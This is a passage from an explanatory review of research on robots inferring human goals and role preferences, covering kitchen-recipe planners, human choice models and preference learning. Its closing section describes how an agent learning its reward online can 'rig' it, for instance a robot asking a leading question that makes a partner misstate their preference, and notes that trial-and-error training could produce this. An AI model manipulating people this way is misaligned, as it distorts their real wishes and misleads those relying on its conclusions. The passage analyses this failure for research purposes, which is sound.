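| Nothing | Spoon, oats or sugar | Spoon, oats or salt | 0.33 bits |
| Sugar | Spoon or oats | Spoon, oats or salt | 0.19 bits |
| Spoon | Oats or sugar | Oats or salt | 0.50 bits |
| Spoon and oats | Sugar | Salt | 1 bit |

Fetching the sugar is worse than fetching nothing, because it removes the action that would have identified a parfait maker and is useless if the person wants oatmeal. Fetching the spoon also removes an option, but people with either goal would have taken it, so that choice would not have shown which goal the person had. Taking the bait role in the monster game has the same problem as fetching the sugar, since it removes the option that would reveal the most about the person's goal.

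The effect would be weaker if people could use their turn for something else. In the last row, if the person instead tidied the counter half the time regardless of what they were cooking, the expected information would fall from 1 bit to 0.5 bits.

### Thirty recipes in a simulated kitchen

The simulation covered 30 recipes for pasta, stew, salad, oatmeal, smoothies and parfaits. Many were variations on the same dish, such as a parfait with nuts and chocolate and another that also had fruit. The simulated person always moved first, followed a valid order for the recipe and made no mistakes. The robot predicted the recipe with a neural network trained on 300,000 action sequences, 10,000 for each recipe. The network was right 83.86% of the time on sequences held back from training.

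The researchers compared their planner with an information-gain planner, Bayesian Delegation (which infers what a partner is doing), and a version of their own planner that ignored earlier events. They averaged the results over the 30 recipes and three trials. Without wasted steps, a recipe took 18.7 steps on average.

| Method | Extra steps | Steps left to the person | Share of the robot's steps wasted |
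|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 0.70 | about 10 | 7% |
| Information gain | 7.02 | about 13 | 55% |
| Planner without history | 9.46 | about 14 | 67% |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | about 15 | 74% |

The last two columns follow from the rules, since the partners took turns and only the robot could make mistakes. With the full planner, the person and the robot shared the work almost equally. With Bayesian Delegation, the person did about four fifths of the useful work.

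The full planner also identified the recipe earliest. Its first correct guess typically came in the first third of the task, and its last wrong guess came around the middle. The timing of the last wrong guess is more meaningful, because any method can guess correctly once by luck.

The version without history shows why a kitchen robot has to remember what the person has done. A state that separates two recipes doesn't help if the person's earlier actions have already ruled one of them out. The robot without history also combined steps that no recipe on the list uses together, such as fetching a glass and then a mixing spoon.

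In a second ablation, Ghose and colleagues removed one term of the cost function at a time. With only the generality term, the robot predicted the recipe well but wasted steps by continuing to take general actions when it should have moved on. With only the belief term, it wasted fewer steps but predicted poorly. The full cost function did better than either term alone on every measure. The good predictions came mainly from the generality term, which makes sense if its main effect is to use up shared actions.

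The size of the planner's advantage depends on the set-up. In the BALI tests, the planner that steered towards informative choices also used critical decision points and past actions, and had access to 30 recipes. It still wasted 2.12 steps per task, three times as many as the full planner did here, though the BALI recipes were somewhat longer, averaging 22.7 steps.

### What Bayesian Delegation was designed for

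The weakest method in the table comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, who designed it for a different problem. Their agents cook together in a grid-like kitchen inspired by the video game *Overcooked*. Everyone knows the recipe, but nobody knows who is doing which part. Each agent keeps a belief over *allocations*, which assign every cook to a sub-task:

$$P(\text{allocation}\mid\text{history})\propto P(\text{allocation})\prod_t\prod_i P(a_i^t\mid\text{sub-task}_i,s_t)$$

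The last term is a noisily rational model of how cook $i$ would move while working on their sub-task. With two cooks and two sub-tasks, chopping a tomato and chopping lettuce, there are four allocations, including two in which both cooks work on the same sub-task. If a cook steps towards the tomato, and that step is three times as likely for someone chopping the tomato as for someone chopping lettuce, the probability that the cook is chopping the tomato rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The agent then acts on the most likely allocation.

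In nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, pairs using Bayesian Delegation finished in 35.3 steps on average, compared with 71.1 for pairs in which each agent did whatever it could finish soonest. Pairs took 37.6 steps when they never updated their beliefs, and 50.4 when they did update them but started with equal probabilities for every allocation. The starting belief, which favoured sub-tasks the cooks could finish quickly, therefore contributed more than learning from the partner's actions did.

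Wang and colleagues also asked 45 people to watch scenes of two agents cooking and judge what each agent was doing. Bayesian Delegation matched their judgments better than four simpler versions of it did. The participants did not cook with the agents.

In the 30-recipe kitchen, the hidden variable was the recipe. The researchers adapted the method to take turns, look two moves ahead and earn a reward for each action that fitted the most likely recipe. Many recipes share their early steps, so the most likely one is often wrong at first, and a robot that acts on it wastes steps. The 11.0 extra steps are evidence against acting on an early guess about the goal, but they provide little evidence about how well the original method infers who is doing what.

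### Whether information gain is short-sighted

Ghose and colleagues attribute the information-gain planner's poor result to short-sightedness, arguing that it takes the most immediately informative action even when a more general one would help the person more. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the planner looked four moves ahead, as far as their own did. In the spoon-and-sugar example, maximizing information gain even means fetching the spoon, the more general action, because that leads to a more informative choice than fetching the sugar.

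Another possible explanation is the planner's other term, which rewards actions that fit the most likely recipe and penalizes others. The researchers added this term when they adapted a method that Sadigh and colleagues designed for driving. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.4 to a parfait with nuts, 0.3 to one with fruit and 0.3 to oatmeal. With a reward or penalty of 1, fetching nuts and fetching oats each score +1, because both fit the most likely recipe. If the robot weighted the score by the probability of each recipe, oats would still score +1, because all three dishes need them, but nuts would score −0.2.

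In Sadigh and colleagues' original driving method, the task reward depends on the robot's current belief. The kitchen version left this out, which removed a reason to prefer general actions, while the full planner had a term that rewarded them directly. The 7.02 extra steps may be due more to this difference than to any flaw in information gain.

The version without history also counts against the explanation, because it measured informativeness by disagreement between goals yet wasted more steps than the information-gain planner. A fairer test would give both planners the same generality term and the same access to history, and change only the measure of information. Until someone runs that test, the simulation supports using general actions more strongly than it supports choosing $M$ over information gain.

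The size of the planner's advantage may also depend on its hand-picked weights of 1 and 10. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier formulation by Amato and Baisero (2019), in which an observer also has its own task, used a hand-designed reward function.

### Two dishes with a physical robot

One of the researchers then cooked two dishes with a robot arm, using artificial ingredients and coloured beads for liquids. The researcher described each step aloud so that the robot did not have to recognise actions on video, and made the same first move with every method so that none started with more information than another.

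| Extra steps | Kale and tomato smoothie | Nut and chocolate parfait |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 1 | 3 |
| Information gain | 7 | 8 |
| Planner without history | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 10 | 10 |

For the smoothie, the full planner fetched yogurt and collected water while the person added the more distinctive ingredients. It had identified the recipe with certainty by the tenth step. The information-gain planner fetched an onion, and Bayesian Delegation poured tomato into the pan instead of the blender.

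With the parfait, the full planner fetched strawberries and blueberries that the person didn't want, because it had confused the dish with another parfait that contains nuts, chocolate and fruit. The two recipes are hard to tell apart by watching, since everything the person does for the simpler one also fits the other. To learn that the person doesn't want fruit, the robot has to notice that they haven't fetched any, or ask.

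The robot and its partner made each dish once with each method, and the partner knew what the study was about. The two runs show that the planner can control a real arm and that it behaves much as it did in simulation, but they don't show how an ordinary cook would respond.

### Herding an opponent

Ghose, Lewkowicz and colleagues first used critical decision points in a competitive game, in *Planning with Critical Decision Points*. A seeker robot tries to catch a hider that follows one of several routes. The seeker knows the possible routes but not which one the hider is following, and it sees the hider only when the hider comes into view of its camera. The later paper repeats these experiments alongside the cooking ones.

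Since the seeker often can't see what the hider has done, it calculates $M$ for each square of the map in advance and ignores history. It then minimizes

$$C=\frac{\lambda_1C_{\text{task}}+\lambda_2\,d}{b(g)}$$

where $C_{\text{task}}$ includes the distance between the two robots, $d$ is the hider's expected distance from the nearest critical decision point, and $b(g)$ is the probability of the route the seeker is planning for. A shorter distance is better, so this formula needs no minus sign. Dividing by the belief makes plans for unlikely routes expensive: a cost of 3 becomes 6 at a probability of 0.5 and 30 at a probability of 0.1.

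The robots here have no shared actions to use up, so the seeker instead exploits the fixed evasive move that the hider makes whenever it sees the seeker. The seeker comes into view to drive the hider towards a critical decision point, then moves out of sight. The hider resumes its route, and its next turn shows where it is heading.

The researchers set the threshold for a critical decision point at 4, with six to eight possible routes per map. $M$ seems to count the routes that diverge at a square, since they give it as 4 in their illustration of four routes leading in four directions, which has six disagreeing pairs. If so, a square needs at least four diverging routes to meet the threshold. This makes it much more informative than if $M$ counted pairs, because then one route that differed from five others would create five disagreements and pass the threshold on its own.

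In four simulated environments, with 20 games per experiment, the steering robot caught the hider sooner than either a robot that explored at random or one that tried to get as close as possible to the hider. The robot that tried to get close often did badly because the hider kept seeing it. The hider's evasive moves then hid its actual route, much as a robot's early commitment can hide its partner's preference.

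In a test with physical robots, a researcher drove the hider through five games for each of six routes. The steering robot took 27 steps on average to catch the hider. The robot that explored at random took 39 more steps, and the one that chased the hider took 24 more. Neither of these two robots chose its movements to gain information, so the results support steering in general but don't show that critical decision points are better than another measure. The results also depend on a hider that always reacts in the same way and never learns that the seeker is exploiting this.

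### A known list and a partner with no preferred jobs

Both planners need a complete list of possible goals and a bank of ways people would pursue each one. Without the list, the robot can't tell which actions are general, because that depends on which goals it is considering. A spoon is useful for every parfait and bowl of oatmeal on the list, but it may not be useful for a dish that was left off.

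The BALI experiments give some idea of how much the list helps. For tests without the list, the researchers replaced the planner based on critical decision points with a version that used a language model to judge which actions seemed likely, and mistakes rose to 11.75 per task. The two versions also chose their actions differently, so the missing list may not explain the whole increase.

The simulated cooks also suited the planner because they followed the same recipe models that produced the network's training data, never changed their minds and took turns without pausing. Real cooks might fetch several things at once, or start with the distinctive ingredients without any steering. Ghose and colleagues list most of these assumptions as limitations and propose generating the goals and the ways of achieving them from demonstrations or language.

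The kitchen also leaves out preferences about who does what. Either partner can do any step, and the simulated person doesn't care which ones they get. A robot that uses up the general actions, such as collecting the water and the spoons, leaves the person with the steps specific to the dish. This division works well if the robot only needs to identify the recipe, but it takes a role away from a person who would have liked to collect the water. The robot may learn which dish they want without learning which part of the cooking they wanted to do.

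## What a person's choice reveals

Even a free choice between two roles doesn't always show which one the person prefers. The robot's conclusion depends on its model of how people choose. In the simplest model, people take the role they like best. But people may also consider what the robot wants, what it is about to do, or what it will conclude from their choice.

### Giving way to the robot

Suppose a person in the monster game values bait at 1.5 and shooting at 1. They know the robot gets 2 for bait and 1 for shooting, and they care about the team's total.

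| Person's choice | Person's reward | Robot's reward | Team's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bait | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Shooter | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The person shoots, although they would rather be bait. If they value bait at $h_B$ and shooting at $h_S$, they take bait only when

$$h_B+1>h_S+2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad h_B-h_S>1$$

If the person chooses to be the bait, the robot can conclude that they prefer that role to shooting, and more strongly than the robot does. If they choose to shoot, the robot can conclude only that their preference for being the bait is no stronger than its own, so they may prefer either role.

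That is enough for these two partners to divide the work, but not for someone else who works with the person. Suppose a second robot gets 1 for being bait and 1.2 for shooting. The team earns 2.7 if the person is bait and only 2 if the person shoots. If the first robot has passed on the conclusion that this person prefers shooting, the second will choose to be bait and the team will earn 0.7 less. Zhao and colleagues want knowledge about a person to carry over to other robots, but this works only if the first robot allows for the person's consideration toward it.

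The person also has to know what the robot wants. If they wrongly think the robot doesn't mind either role, they take the bait role, the team earns 2.5 instead of 3, and the robot overestimates how much they wanted that role.

### Five human models

The table compares the main human models by what the robot could conclude if the person shoots.

| Human model | How the person chooses | What the robot can conclude if they shoot |
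|---|---|---|
| Considers only their own reward | Takes the role they like best | They prefer shooting |
| Expects the robot's best response | Takes the role with the highest team total, assuming the robot does its part | They don't prefer bait by more than the robot does |
| Averages over the robot's actions | Takes the role with the highest average total, whatever the robot does | They don't prefer bait enough to risk a clash |
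| Teaches | Also considers what the robot will learn | They think the robot should see them shoot |
| Adapts | Follows the robot's lead with some probability | They wanted to shoot, or they gave in |

The second and third models differ only if the partners can get in each other's way. Suppose both choose at once, and the team loses 4 if both act as bait and earns nothing if both shoot. A person who values bait at 5 and shooting at 1 would earn the team 6 by being bait while the robot shoots, and 3 if the roles are reversed. If they expect the robot to shoot, they choose bait. If they think the robot is equally likely to do either, bait is worth $(6-4)/2=1$ on average and shooting is worth $(3+0)/2=1.5$, so they shoot. A robot that assumes the second model would conclude that this person doesn't much want to be bait, when they shot only because they feared a clash. In Zhao and colleagues'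 simulations, the robots did well with both kinds of people, probably because the two rules usually led to the same choice.

All five models can include random mistakes, but some apparent mistakes aren't random. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues argue that the noisily rational model makes sense when people choose between guaranteed rewards, such as $100 and $130, but that real choices usually involve risk. Someone who enjoys being bait may still choose to shoot because the bait sometimes gets killed. A robot that ignores caution would wrongly infer that the person dislikes being bait.

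### When both partners wait

A considerate person who doesn't know what the robot wants has good reason to wait. If the robot is also waiting to see what the person wants, neither learns anything and the team loses time. This could happen in the spaceship game, where both partners can wait. Zhao and colleagues' belief update would not end the standoff. If waiting is a worse choice than taking a role under every possible human reward, every reward gets the same low score and the robot's belief doesn't change. The robot then has the same reason to wait on the next turn.

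The standoff has two good solutions, since either the person or the robot can go first. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* notes that most real problems have several such equilibria, and that without a signal it is impossible to know which one the partners will choose. The person is also trying to interpret the robot. Losey and Sadigh (2019) write in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* that people often assume a robot's actions are the best ones for its objective. They might therefore take its waiting as a sign that it has no preference or wants them to go first.

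A robot can learn from the delay if its model of the person includes politeness. Suppose it knows that the person would rather be bait, but not whether the preference is strong (they value bait at 5) or mild (1.5). A person with a strong preference waits on a given turn with probability 0.2, and one with a mild preference with probability 0.8 (invented numbers). If the robot starts from even odds, its probability that the preference is strong falls to 0.20 after one turn on which both wait, and to 0.06 after two. The robot should leave bait to the person as long as this probability is above 1/7, so it should take bait itself after the second wait.

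### People who teach

A person who knows that the robot is trying to learn may choose an action because it is easy to interpret. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, worked out how a robot could take advantage of this in an assistance game. They call the person *pedagogic*, because they take the robot's learning into account, and the robot *pragmatic*, because it interprets their actions with this in mind. Their human model is noisily rational, but the value of an action now depends on the robot's belief $b_R$:

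$$P(a_H\mid s,b_R,a_R;\theta)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,b_R,a_H,a_R;\theta)\big)$$

$Q$ is the best total the team can expect after the two actions, including the benefit of a better-informed robot. The person teaches when a robot that knows more would be more helpful, and has no separate wish to teach. The robot uses the same formula in its Bayes update. This is circular, since an action's value depends on how the robot will interpret it, which in turn depends on that value. Fisac and colleagues solve this by working backwards from the end of the task, finding a consistent pair of choices and interpretations at each step. They assume that the person can work out the robot's belief and sees the robot's action before choosing their own.

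In one example, a person wants tomato soup, but the robot thinks they want a salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The salad also needs spinach, while the soup needs puréed tomatoes, which only the robot can make. On the second turn, the person waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make this clear, so the person must want soup. A literal robot sees the same actions but assumes the person is acting as if the robot already knew the dish, so it fails to work out that they want soup.

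Fisac and colleagues then simulated tasks with four recipes, which the robot initially treated as equally likely. The table gives the share of tasks in which the team cooked the right dish.

| How reliable the person is | Person ignores the robot's learning, robot reads literally | Person teaches, robot reads pragmatically |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta=1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta=2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta=5$ | 46% | 97% |
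| Never errs | 71% | 100% |

A person who taught the robot but made some mistakes did better than one who made none but ignored the robot's learning. Malik and colleagues also found that teaching emerged in larger versions of the problem. But in each column of the table the robot's assumption about the person is correct, so the results don't show what happens if it is wrong. Fisac and colleagues point out that several codes can work equally well. A person could press a blue button to ask for a blue object or a red one, as long as the robot interprets the press the same way. People tend to settle on the obvious code, and the theory doesn't explain how they do so.

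### Which mistake is safer

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked whether it is worse for a robot to assume a person is teaching when they aren't, or to assume they aren't when they are. In their example, a robot watches a person walk to a goal and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person, who is only trying to reach the goal, is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching always uses the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

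Suppose the two rules are equally likely at first and the robot sees the person use the pavement. A robot that expects a literal person becomes 67% sure that the grass is forbidden, while a robot that expects a teacher becomes certain. But a literal person who is allowed on the grass still uses the pavement half the time, and the second robot would then be certain of the wrong rule. If the person is a teacher, the first robot leans towards the right rule but is less sure than it could be.

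Their proof covers any game in which both partners receive the same payoff. Let $V_{TL}$ be the payoff when the person teaches and the robot is literal, meaning that it expects a literal person. The first letter stands for the person and the second for what the robot expects, and the four possible pairs rank as follows:

$$V_{TT}\ge V_{TL}\ge V_{LL}\ge V_{LT}$$

A teaching person does at least as well with a robot that expects teaching as with a literal robot, because the robot that expects teaching is the best response to a teaching person. With a literal robot, a teaching person does at least as well as a literal person. A literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with one that expects teaching, because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. A robot that wrongly expects teaching therefore never does better than one that wrongly expects a literal person,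 whatever the task.

Milli and Dragan tested this on existing data from 60 people who moved through a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or deducted 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In one condition, people were asked only to earn points. In the other, they also received the points earned by a learner who would watch their route. People in this second condition were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over them.

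As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But even with teachers, the literal robot did slightly better than the robot that expected teaching, though not significantly. Milli and Dragan attribute this to differences in how much people teach, and they found evidence of such differences. The learners in the experiment were other people, and people might teach a robot differently. Still, the result fits the pilot study by Zhao and colleagues, in which the robot that expected teaching had the lowest score.

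Letting the robot estimate how pedagogic each person was made no difference. Milli and Dragan also showed that a human model can predict people's actions better and still lead to worse conclusions about what they want. In an invented example, people who prefer bait hesitate on 60% of first turns, and people who prefer shooting on 70%. Model A predicts rates of 66% and 64%. Model B predicts that people who prefer bait never hesitate and the others always do. Model A's rates are closer to the true ones, but they wrongly imply that a person who hesitates is more likely to prefer bait.

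| | Predicts the action correctly | Guesses the preference correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65% | 45% |
| Model B | 55% | 55% |

Model A is close to the true rates, but it reverses the small difference between the two groups, and the robot uses that difference to infer the preference. Checking how well a human model predicts behaviour is therefore not enough.

### People who adapt

A person may also change course because of what the robot is doing. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes this with the person's *adaptability*, a number $\alpha$. If the two are pursuing different goals, the person switches to the robot's goal with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise keeps their own. The person judges the robot's goal only from its last few moves. In this study one move was enough, because most people who switched did so in response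 to the robot's previous action.

A person used a joystick to steer a robot arm towards one of two bottles. The robot kept a joint belief over the person's goal and their adaptability, $\alpha$. At first it moved straight ahead, which brought it closer to both bottles. If the person kept pushing left while the robot turned right, a low $\alpha$ became more probable and the robot switched to the left. If they began pushing right, the robot inferred that they were adaptable and kept going right. A robot that assumed fixed goals would have taken the push to the right as evidence that the person had wanted the right-hand bottle all along.

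The experiment had 51 participants. Each said which bottle they wanted first, and the researchers then made the other one the better goal, worth 11 points instead of 10. The adaptive robot lost 0.32 points for every step of disagreement, so it could disagree for about three steps before the penalty outweighed the extra point. Of the 16 people who worked with this robot, 12 went to the other bottle in at least one of three trials, and 9 did so in the last. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot followed them ever changed. Participants trusted the adaptive robot more than one that ignored them, and not significantly more or less than the one that followed them.

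The final bottle was therefore a poor guide to which one these people had first wanted. Their first preference was probably weak, since the bottles stood symmetrically on a table and the experimenter had just asked them to pick one. Fewer people might give up a role they cared about.

People can also adapt by learning what the robot can do. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017), 60 people each cleared a table with a robot three times. They didn't know that the robot might knock a bin off the table, or that it couldn't lift the farther bottle when it was full. The human-robot team earned a point for each object that ended up in a bin.

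| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the closest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Tries to pick up both | 0 | 0 | 4 |

One robot assumed people learn only about the action they have just seen. It tried to pick up both bottles at once and failed, so that people would know to empty the farther bottle in the next round. The other assumed seeing any failure would teach people everything. It started with the closest bottle and tried both in the second round. By then people knew about the bin but usually not about the weight, and in one version 6 out of 10 left the bottle full. Teams with the first robot earned 42% more than teams with the second when the robot had to work out whether people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked them and told the robot.

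The people who left the bottle full were doing what seemed best given what they knew about the robot; they had no preference for full bottles. Similarly, in a task with roles, someone might insist on shooting because they think the robot can't aim.

### Confident and wrong

Repeated observation makes the robot's error worse if it misinterprets every choice in the same way. Suppose the considerate person values bait at 1.5 and shooting at 1, but shoots every time for the robot's sake. The robot assumes that people consider only their own reward, with $\beta=2$, and is deciding between these values and the reverse. Each time the person shoots, the odds that they prefer shooting rise by a factor of $e^{0.5\times2}\approx2.7$. Starting from even odds, the robot is 99.3% sure after five rounds that the person prefers shooting, although they prefer bait.

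Probing doesn't fix the robot's wrong model of how people choose. The robot expects to learn 0.16 bits from the first free choice, so an information bonus gives it a reason to offer more such choices. The entropy of its belief falls as planned, but the robot computes that entropy with the wrong model. With the right model and a person who makes no mistakes, the belief would stay at even odds, because people with either preference would shoot.

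A different situation would be more useful than repeating the same one. If the robot's own rewards for the two roles were equal, the person would have no reason to give up their preferred role for the robot's sake and would choose the bait role. A robot that assumes people are selfish would not expect this choice. Because none of its hypotheses explains both this choice and the earlier one, it could only treat one of them as a mistake.

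### Keeping several human models in play

A robot can avoid relying on one explanation by treating the human model itself as something to learn. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a driver who slows down in front of a robot car. The driver may be showing the car that it should slow down too, or inviting it to pass. If $\phi$ is the person's strategy, the robot updates a joint belief:

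$$b'(\theta,\phi)\propto b(\theta,\phi)\,P(a_H\mid\theta,\phi)$$

In the monster game, this robot might begin with four equally likely combinations: the person mildly prefers either bait or shooting, and is either selfish or considerate. If the person shoots, the robot can rule out only a selfish person who prefers bait. The probability that the person prefers bait falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and stays there however often they shoot. If the robot's rewards are equal in a later round and the person takes bait, the only combination left is a considerate person who prefers bait. This robot learns less from each choice than a robot with a single model would, but it doesn't become sure of something false.

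Losey and O'Malley tested the idea on a simulated robot that sorts ten screws into short and long. The person knows where the boundary is and points to one short screw at a time. Some people choose the short screw closest to the boundary, with some error, and others pick any short screw. If someone points to a very short screw, the boundary is probably nearby if they use the first strategy, but it could be much higher if they use the second. Over several turns, the spread of the person's choices helps the robot work out which strategy they use.

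Across 100,000 simulated people, the robot with a joint belief sorted more screws correctly than robots that assumed one strategy or the other. It also did better than a robot that considered both strategies but never updated their probabilities. In another test, 90% of people used the first strategy, but the robot assumed the two were equally common. The robot that never updated did worse than one that assumed everyone used the first strategy. The robot with a joint belief still approached the performance of one that knew each person's strategy.

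The simulated people always followed one of the two strategies the robot considered and never switched. With real people, Milli and Dragan's robot gained nothing from estimating how much they were teaching. So the simulation is better evidence that the method can recover from a wrong starting belief than that it will work when none of its models is quite right.

A person's strategy can also change during the task. The robot in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* accounts for such changes and considers a range of possible preferences instead of one fixed estimate. It lets a stubborn partner lead. Twenty people gave feedback for the study, but the researchers measured the performance improvement in simulation.

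### When the person changes their mind

Everything so far assumes that the person wants the same thing throughout. A robot can allow for changes by adjusting its belief before each update:

$$\tilde b(g)=\sum_{g'}P(g\mid g')\,b(g')$$

Here $P(g\mid g')$ is the probability that someone pursuing goal $g'$ has just switched to $g$. Suppose the robot is 99.99% sure that a person is making a salad when they switch to a stew, and each of their new actions is four times as likely for a stew as for a salad. A robot that assumes a fixed goal needs seven such actions before it thinks the stew is more likely. A robot that allows a 5% chance of a switch at each step needs only two, but it can never be quite as sure of a goal that hasn't changed.

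This adjustment doesn't show which of the person's earlier actions still matter. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose and colleagues combine a way of deciding this with their rule for choosing the action that supports the most plausible recipes. The method has four steps:

1. The robot keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe, and adds every new action to all of them.
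2. If none of the subsets fits any recipe any longer, the robot concludes that the goal has changed.
3. It then looks for earlier actions that could still be useful. It drops those that few recipes need first, until the rest fit a recipe together with the newest action, and keeps up to three such subsets.
4. It plans ahead from each subset and takes the action with the lowest combined cost.

Suppose someone making a berry smoothie has fetched berries and switched on the blender, and then pours yogurt into a glass. No smoothie recipe fits all three actions. The robot can ignore the blender and still count the berries as evidence, which leaves a parfait as the explanation. The robot may miss a switch from a salad to a stew if the person has only fetched vegetables that both dishes need, but this does no harm, because everything they have done also fits the stew.

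The simulation used 30 recipes. Any recipe could be the first goal and any other the second, which gives 870 pairs, and the researchers averaged the results over three trials of each pair. One kind of simulated person never switched goals. Another switched once, at a random point, and a third did the same but also made mistakes on 10% of steps. The tasks took 28.7 steps on average without mistakes.

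The main comparison was with Recursive Bayesian, a method by Jain and Argall that uses the adjustment above but looks only at recent actions and doesn't try to influence the person. When the goal stayed the same, both methods usually made their last wrong guess around the middle of the task. When the goal changed, the new method recognised the second goal sooner, was right more of the time and wasted fewer steps, including with people who made mistakes. Two planners designed for fixed goals, the earlier one based on critical decision points and one that maximized information gain, had difficulty when the goal changed.

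The new method differs from Recursive Bayesian both in how it remembers past actions and in how it steers the person, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. Its results with error-prone people are encouraging because, at the error rate tested, someone who takes 14 steps has a 77% chance of making at least one mistake. The robot always keeps the newest action, so it may treat a mistake as a sign of a new goal until later actions contradict it.

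The researchers also tried both methods on a physical robot, with one researcher as the cook. The cook switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait at the same point each time. The new method detected the change when the yogurt went into the glass, and the robot then helped with the parfait. Recursive Bayesian didn't detect it until the last step. The robot's prediction counted as correct if the right recipe was among its top three. This was a single demonstration by someone who knew how the method worked.

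Nobody can skip a turn in this kitchen, so the robot never has to decide whether a pause means that someone is reconsidering. Its list of goals also contains only recipes, so it cannot represent a change in which task a person prefers. Someone who has chopped vegetables for half an hour may still want the same stew but now prefer to stir.

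## Learning a preference without changing it

The robot can also change a person's preference. If the robot in the monster game always takes the bait role, its partner gets a lot of practice at shooting and may come to like it. The robot would then be right that this person likes shooting, but it would have caused the preference it was trying to measure.

### Four reasons a person might shoot

When the robot sees its partner shoot, any of four effects of its own behaviour could be the reason.

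| Effect of the robot's action | Example | What the person picks later, if the robot stays out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals a preference | The robot waits, and a person who likes shooting shoots | Shooting |
| Constrains the choice | The robot takes bait, so the person has to shoot | Whichever role they prefer |
| Persuades the person | The robot tells someone who prefers bait that the monster is unusually fast today | Bait, once they learn that this isn't true |
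| Changes what they want | After many rounds, someone who preferred bait has come to prefer shooting | Shooting |

A persuaded person values the two roles as before but expects something different to happen in them. A later free choice can expose a constraint or a false claim. But the robot needs evidence from before it acted to tell whether it revealed a preference or created one, because the person freely chooses to shoot in both cases.

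People don't always notice when they are being influenced. *Sense and Sensibility* (2025), a study of social robots and high-school students, distinguishes "persuasion", in which people typically perceive an attempt to change their minds, from "conformity", in which they adjust to others' opinions without perceiving one. A robot car that nudges towards another lane doesn't signal why, so a human driver may change course without knowing that the car was testing them.

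One manoeuvre can have several of these effects. In the simulated merge in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, the robot car's probing led it to see the other driver as cooperative, but also influenced the driver's intention to yield. The car can merge safely whether the driver was already cooperative or yielded because of the probing, but if it remembered this driver as cooperative, it might misjudge them the next time they met.

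### When the robot can steer the answer

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximize it. Such an agent can gain by learning a reward that is easy to satisfy. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success is easier in banking, so the child earns 10 points as a banker and 1 as a doctor.

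A learning process $\rho$ is a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions $R$ after a complete history $h$. The process is *riggable* if the learner can change the reward function it expects to learn by changing its own policy $\pi$. In other words, this average depends on $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R\Big]$$

The process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward depends only on a fact about the world, $\mu$, which the learner can discover but not alter:

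$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

If the parents agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child then can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask, but when the parents would disagree, the "correct" career still depends on which one the child asks.

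In the riggable case, suppose that asking the mother has a penalty of 1 point. The child still asks her, because $10-1=9$ exceeds the 1 point from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better under either fixed goal, with 10 points instead of 9 for banking and 1 instead of 0 for medicine. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can produce this kind of waste, at least after its reward functions are relabeled.

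A robot could do the same in the monster game. The team earns 7 when the robot is bait for a partner who likes shooting, and 6 when the robot shoots for a partner who likes being bait. Suppose the partner prefers being bait and will say so if asked neutrally, but will say "shooting" if asked a leading question. Asking the leading question subtracts 0.5 from the team's earnings.

| Question | Answer | Robot's role | Total according to the answer | Actual total |
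|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Bait | Shooter | 6 | 6 |
| Leading | Shooting | Bait | 6.5 | 2.5 |

A robot that treats the answer as the person's reward, and plans to maximize the total under that reward, asks the leading question.

An assistance game with a correct human model doesn't create this incentive. The person's type is fixed at the start, and the robot takes its own influence into account when it interprets the answer. If everyone says "shooting" in reply to the leading question, the answer is no more informative than a forced action. For any robot action, the average of the possible new beliefs equals the current one:

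$$\sum_{a_H}P(a_H\mid b,a_R)\,b'(\theta)=b(\theta)$$

The protection disappears if the human model leaves out the robot's influence. Suppose the two types are equally likely and the robot assumes that answers are 90% accurate, whatever the wording, but the leading question gets "shooting" from everyone who prefers shooting and from 80% of those who don't. The robot then hears "shooting" 90% of the time, so its average belief that the person prefers shooting rises from 0.50 to $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$. A robot trained by trial and error could learn that this question raises its score, even if nobody intended it to manipulate people.

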